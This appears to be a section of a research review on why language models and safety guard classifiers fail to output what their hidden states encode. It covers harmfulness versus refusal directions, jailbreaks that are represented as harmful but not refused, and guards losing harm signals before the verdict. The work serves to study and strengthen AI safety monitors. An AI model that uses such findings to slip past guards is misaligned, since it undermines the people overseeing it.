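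At the end of the request, the hidden states of harmful prompts that a model answered were closer to those of harmful prompts it refused than to those of harmless prompts it answered. After the template tokens, the reverse was true. At the earlier position, the hidden states therefore cluster by harmfulness, and at the later one by whether the model will answer or refuse. The directions that Zhao and colleagues computed for these two distinctions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

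Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a chat model refuse, so counting refusals can't distinguish their effects. The researchers therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request to make a cake, the normal answer is "No", which also resembles a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the normal answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", and so did adding the refusal direction.

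Zhao and colleagues conclude that models represent some jailbreaks as harmful but don't refuse them. This would explain why refusals can be a poor measure of what a chat model represents. It explains a gap between a guard's representations and its verdict less well, because a guard's task is to judge harm. The cake and bomb test also asked for that judgment, and the written answer followed the harmfulness direction. The explanation would fit better if a guard's fine-tuning had linked "unsafe" to the refusal direction instead. Repeating the same edits on a guard would test for that.

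The researchers also built Latent Guard, a classifier that uses the chat model's harmfulness information. It was competitive with a separate fine-tuned guard, and better on jailbreaks that use persuasion and on harmless prompts that models wrongly refuse. The classifier and the guard have different weights, so this result does not measure the gap between a single model's internal representations and its output. Mishra and colleagues found that a word-frequency classifier ranked harmful prompts better than Latent Guard, which suggests caution about how much Latent Guard depends on a deep representation of harm.

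### Recognising an unsolvable problem and saying so

Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, looked for a similar separation in mathematics. They used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 versions that lacked essential information or contained a contradiction. One of these was to count the number plates with two different letters, given that the two letters must be the same, and Llama 3.1 8B calculated an answer anyway.

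The researchers trained two probes on each of seven models. A knowledge probe predicts whether a problem is solvable, and a verbalization probe predicts whether the model's response treats it as solvable. The knowledge probes had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.87, and the verbalization probes had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions ranged from 0.26 to 0.65.

Prompts that mentioned that a problem might be unsolvable mostly changed the verbalization probe's output. On unsolvable problems, only the verbalization probe changed its prediction in 19 to 55% of cases, and only the knowledge probe did in 7 to 18%. Xiros and colleagues take this as evidence that such hints change a model's responses more than its internal knowledge.

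Two probes trained on labels that often disagree will tend to learn different directions, so a low cosine similarity between them is partly a result of the method. The knowledge probe may also detect traces of the editing, such as a missing quantity, even if the model does not represent that no solution exists. Comparing two knowledge probes trained on separate halves of the problems would show how much of the difference in direction is noise.

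Steering Qwen3 4B's hidden states along the two directions together made the model recognise more unsolvable problems. Unless the steering was limited to tokens where the knowledge probe detected unsolvability, it also made the model give up on as many as 60 to 80% of the solvable ones. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, the same edits changed the probes' readings but had no detectable effect on the answers. The information can be decoded in all seven models, but its influence on the output is much less certain.

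The study did not include a guard. In a guard, a verbalization probe would add little, because the verdict score already determines which label the guard writes. It would be more useful to compare the knowledge probe with the verdict score, which again measures the internal–output gap.

### One judgement in two answer formats

A chat model may reach the same internal judgement whatever the answer format, then lose some of it when producing an answer in a particular format. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had five chat models judge the same items both with a rating from 1 to 5 and with a label such as "Yes" or "No".

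For each format, they compared pairs of prompts with opposite correct answers and used gradients to estimate how much each connection between the model's components contributed to the difference. They call the connections that matter in both formats the Latent Evaluator, and those that matter in only one the format-specific branches. Of the 17 attention heads they analysed in Gemma 3 12B on a grammar task, three mattered in both formats, nine only for ratings and five only for labels.

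To test causal influence, the researchers recorded the shared components' activations on a prompt that deserved five stars and copied them into a run that would normally end in a negative label. If the shared components carry the judgement, the label should become positive. The table gives the percentage of labels that changed to positive.

| Task | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
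|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0 | 91.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Entailment | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Reviews | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Preferences | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2 | 7.7 | 5.3 |

The transfer works well in Qwen2.5 7B and mostly fails elsewhere, with fewer than 10% of labels changing in 11 of the 24 tests. Some of the tests had 26 pairs or fewer. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the format-specific branches, which they think pass on the judgement only under some conditions. But one would also expect failures if those branches computed much of the judgement, or if the shared components worked differently in each format. Pushing activations along a single direction still changed answers in cases where copying the whole pattern did not, which supports the researchers' explanation.

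Some of the inconsistency may also come from thresholds. In the paper's main example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake as 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. A judge that counts only 4 and 5 as similar would give both answers without losing information between its judgement and its output.

All five are general models. An unreliable branch is less likely in a guard, because a guard learns a single output format and every training example helps connect its judgement to that format. The two versions of Qwen3Guard, one with a written label and one with a classification head, score almost equally on English prompts, which fits this expectation.

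### Prompts that make the label words improbable

A more basic failure is that the model doesn't write a label at all. In *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026) tested six Llama models on sentiment, news topics and multiple-choice questions. They compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and list the possible labels. Under minimal prompts, the label words often had probabilities between 0.00001 and 0.001.

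Their results for film-review sentiment with base Llama 3.2 3B show what the low probabilities affect and what they do not. The figures are percentages averaged over ten prompts of each kind.

| Measure | Minimal prompts | Prompts with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Combined probability of the two labels | 0.8 | 39.2 |
| Accuracy of the written answer | 1.2 | 64.3 |
| Accuracy when choosing the more probable label | 82.6 | 77.6 |

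With minimal prompts, the model almost never wrote a usable answer, but comparing the two label probabilities gave the right answer 83% of the time. This shows that decisions based on tiny label probabilities need not be close to random, although Pecher and colleagues argue that they are. A verdict score depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, so 0.004 against 0.002 gives the same score as 0.4 against 0.2. Even so, prompts that gave the labels higher probabilities tended to be more accurate, with correlations between 0.34 and 0.76 depending on the model.

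Pecher and colleagues also trained a linear probe on each layer. The probes did well with both kinds of prompt in the middle layers, but their accuracy fell to near chance in the last layers. The researchers interpret this drop as a loss of information close to the output.

The near-chance scores in the last layers probably result from a fault in the probes. With instructions, choosing Llama 3.1 8B's more probable label gave 85% accuracy on sentiment, and a well-fitted probe on the normalised last layer should at least match that.

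Guard training largely prevents low label probability by teaching the model to put nearly all the probability on its labels. The problem is mainly a risk before that training, as with the malformed output of untuned Llama 2. It could return if an operator later fine-tunes the guard on ordinary instructions, which may have happened to WildGuard in Hossain and colleagues' experiment.

### The right value behind a wrong answer

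The clearest case of a model failing to report information that can be read from its hidden state comes from a simple memory task. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) gave small language models prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, include long stretches of filler, and ask for the first key's value. In a harder version, the prompt gives the same key several values in turn and asks for the first. The answer is always one of about 50 words.

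The researchers separate two kinds of error. In a gating error, the model's most probable next word isn't one of the candidates, as when a guard writes something other than a label. In a binding error, the model chooses the wrong candidate. They measure binding as the correct candidate's logit minus the highest logit of any other candidate. In a guard with two labels, this equals the verdict score when the correct label is "unsafe" and the negative of that score when the correct label is "safe".

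The table gives their results for Qwen2.5 3B. The probe reads the last layer at the position where the model answers, and its accuracy is measured only on binding errors. Guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Task | Filler length in tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy on binding errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0 | 73.9 |
| Two keys | 512 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| One key, several values | 256 | 6.9 | 35.4 |
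| One key, several values | 512 | 0.0 | 12.4 |

The 74% result is striking because that setting had only about 410 binding errors, or eight per candidate word. The probe and the model's output use the same layer and position, so the loss comes from the direction of the readout rather than its location. But this was the easiest of the four settings, and in the other three the probe also failed on most of the errors.

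For their causal test, Karim and colleagues paired runs in which the model answered correctly with runs in which it failed, partly because the filler contained many decoys. They copied one layer's attention or feed-forward output at a time from the successful run into the failing one and measured how much the correct word's logit margin recovered. In three model families, copying late attention outputs tended to restore the correct answer, while late feed-forward networks tended to push the model away from it.

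This shows that the late layers influence the answer, but not that the failing run already contained the answer in a form the model could use. The copied activations come from a run that had the right answer, so they may have supplied it. A more direct test would strengthen the probe's direction within the failing run, using nothing from the successful one, and check whether the model then outputs the correct word.

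Another intervention repeated the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 tokens of filler, this raised Qwen2.5 3B's score on the two-key task from 0 to 399 out of 400, so the model can answer when the evidence is nearby. But each repetition is a new copy of the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model could have used the information the probe found.

The paper also defines routing efficiency, which compares the information the output uses with the information available in the hidden state:

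η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

Here V is the correct value, Y is the model's choice and H is the hidden state. Pimentel and colleagues argue that H almost always contains all the information in the prompt. If so, the denominator of η hardly changes and η mostly reflects how well the model answers, so the probe's accuracy is more informative.

Karim and colleagues tested synthetic tasks, not guards, but a guard faces a similar difficulty when the relevant rule or tool call is thousands of tokens before the verdict. Jiao and Anderson's results on agent logs, where a signal in the middle layers of released guards weakened towards the end, would fit such a failure, but would equally fit a guard whose policy doesn't cover the risk. Repeating the relevant passage just before the verdict would help separate these explanations, since a guard with a policy that omits the risk should still pass the log.

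### Writing reasons before the verdict

A guard that writes out its reasoning does more computation before it chooses a label, and it can refer back to its intermediate conclusions. If going from hidden state to label in a single step loses information about harm, writing out the reasoning first should recover some of it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, ran the most direct test of this in guards. They further trained GuardReasoner, which writes its reasons first, in different ways. One version learned from labels alone, another kept writing reasons, and a third, REALGUARD, used latent reasoning, in which the model feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input a few times without producing words. The table gives F1 averaged over benchmarks, weighted by number of examples.

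| Size | Task | Labels only | Written reasons | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | harmful requests | 78.2 | 78.5 | 79.2 |
| 1B | harmful responses | 79.7 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| 1B | refusals | 86.6 | 88.8 | 89.2 |
| 3B | harmful requests | 81.3 | 80.4 | 81.2 |
| 3B | harmful responses | 80.0 | 79.3 | 81.4 |
| 3B | refusals | 87.6 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| 8B | harmful requests | 81.6 | 80.5 | 83.6 |
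| 8B | harmful responses | 79.9 | 80.8 | 81.2 |
| 8B | refusals | 87.4 | 89.5 | 90.2 |

For judgements of harm, written reasons improved on labels alone in only two of six comparisons, and by less than a point each time. They helped consistently only in detecting refusals, by 1 to 2 points. If the guards had substantial unreported information about harm, writing reasons did not reveal it.

Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The figures come from single training runs, and REALGUARD's F1 on harmful requests had a standard deviation of up to 0.9 across runs. The labels-only version also started from a model trained on written reasons, so it may have kept some of their benefit.

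Comparisons between separately trained guards show slightly larger gains with written reasoning, but mainly on datasets the guards weren't trained on. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) compares several guards with ARBITER, which writes a case for the prompt being safe and then one for it being unsafe before weighing the two. Trained on Aegis 2.0, ARBITER scored 87.2 on that dataset and 84.2 on WildGuardMix, while an earlier guard trained on Aegis 2.0 without written reasoning scored 86.8 and 82.1. Trained on WildGuardMix, ARBITER was nearly level with WildGuard on both datasets. The guards also differ in other ways, so even the 2-point gain on WildGuardMix might have another cause.

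Reasoning also seems to add little to what a classifier can already read from hidden states at the end of the prompt. Chrabąszcz and colleagues applied MLPM to Qwen3 models that reason before answering, once at the last token of the prompt and once at the end of the reasoning. On WildGuardMix, applying it after the reasoning instead of before raised F1 by at most 0.5% in models larger than 1.7B and lowered it in smaller ones.

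That experiment measured a classifier on general models rather than a guard's written verdict, so reasoning could still help a model express what its hidden states already contain. The code reviewers that Wiryadi tested are a possible example, because all five models scored higher after written reasoning. But they were not fine-tuned for the task, and fine-tuning may already give a guard much of the benefit that an untuned model gets from reasoning.

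### Reasoning without words

Latent reasoning did better than written reasons in all nine rows of the REALGUARD table, and at 8B it cut the time per input from 792 to 57 milliseconds. Extra computation can therefore help a guard even when none of it is written out. The advantage might mean that writing the reasons loses information, but the latent version was also trained on a different schedule. When Liu and colleagues trained it without gradually replacing the written reasons, its average F1 fell by 0.4 to 1.1 points. At 8B, that removed most of its lead over written reasons.

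Islam and colleagues' own guard, LR-GUARD, learns from ARBITER but does not write out its reasoning. It adds 32 learned tokens after the prompt, divided among the case for a safe verdict, the case for an unsafe verdict and the comparison of the two, and processes them in one pass. Training makes the tokens' hidden states resemble ARBITER's at the corresponding stage of its reasoning. LR-GUARD scored higher than ARBITER in six of nine comparisons, but the average difference was only 0.2 points. Its training also used the correct labels and left out ARBITER's wrong verdicts, so even a clear advantage would not prove that writing out the reasoning had limited ARBITER's performance.

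To test whether the added tokens affect the verdict, Islam and colleagues replaced these tokens' hidden states in every layer with those from another prompt of similar length that the guard had classified correctly. The guard's confidence in the right verdict rose on average when the two prompts had the same label and generally fell when they had opposite labels.

This is evidence of causal influence inside a guard, which most studies of verbalization lack. But it shows that the verdict responds to information in the hidden states rather than ignoring it. To look for underuse, a researcher could train a probe on the 32 tokens' hidden states and test it on the prompts that LR-GUARD gets wrong. If the probe were often right on those prompts and compared well with a text-only classifier, strengthening the probe's direction in those states should correct the verdicts.
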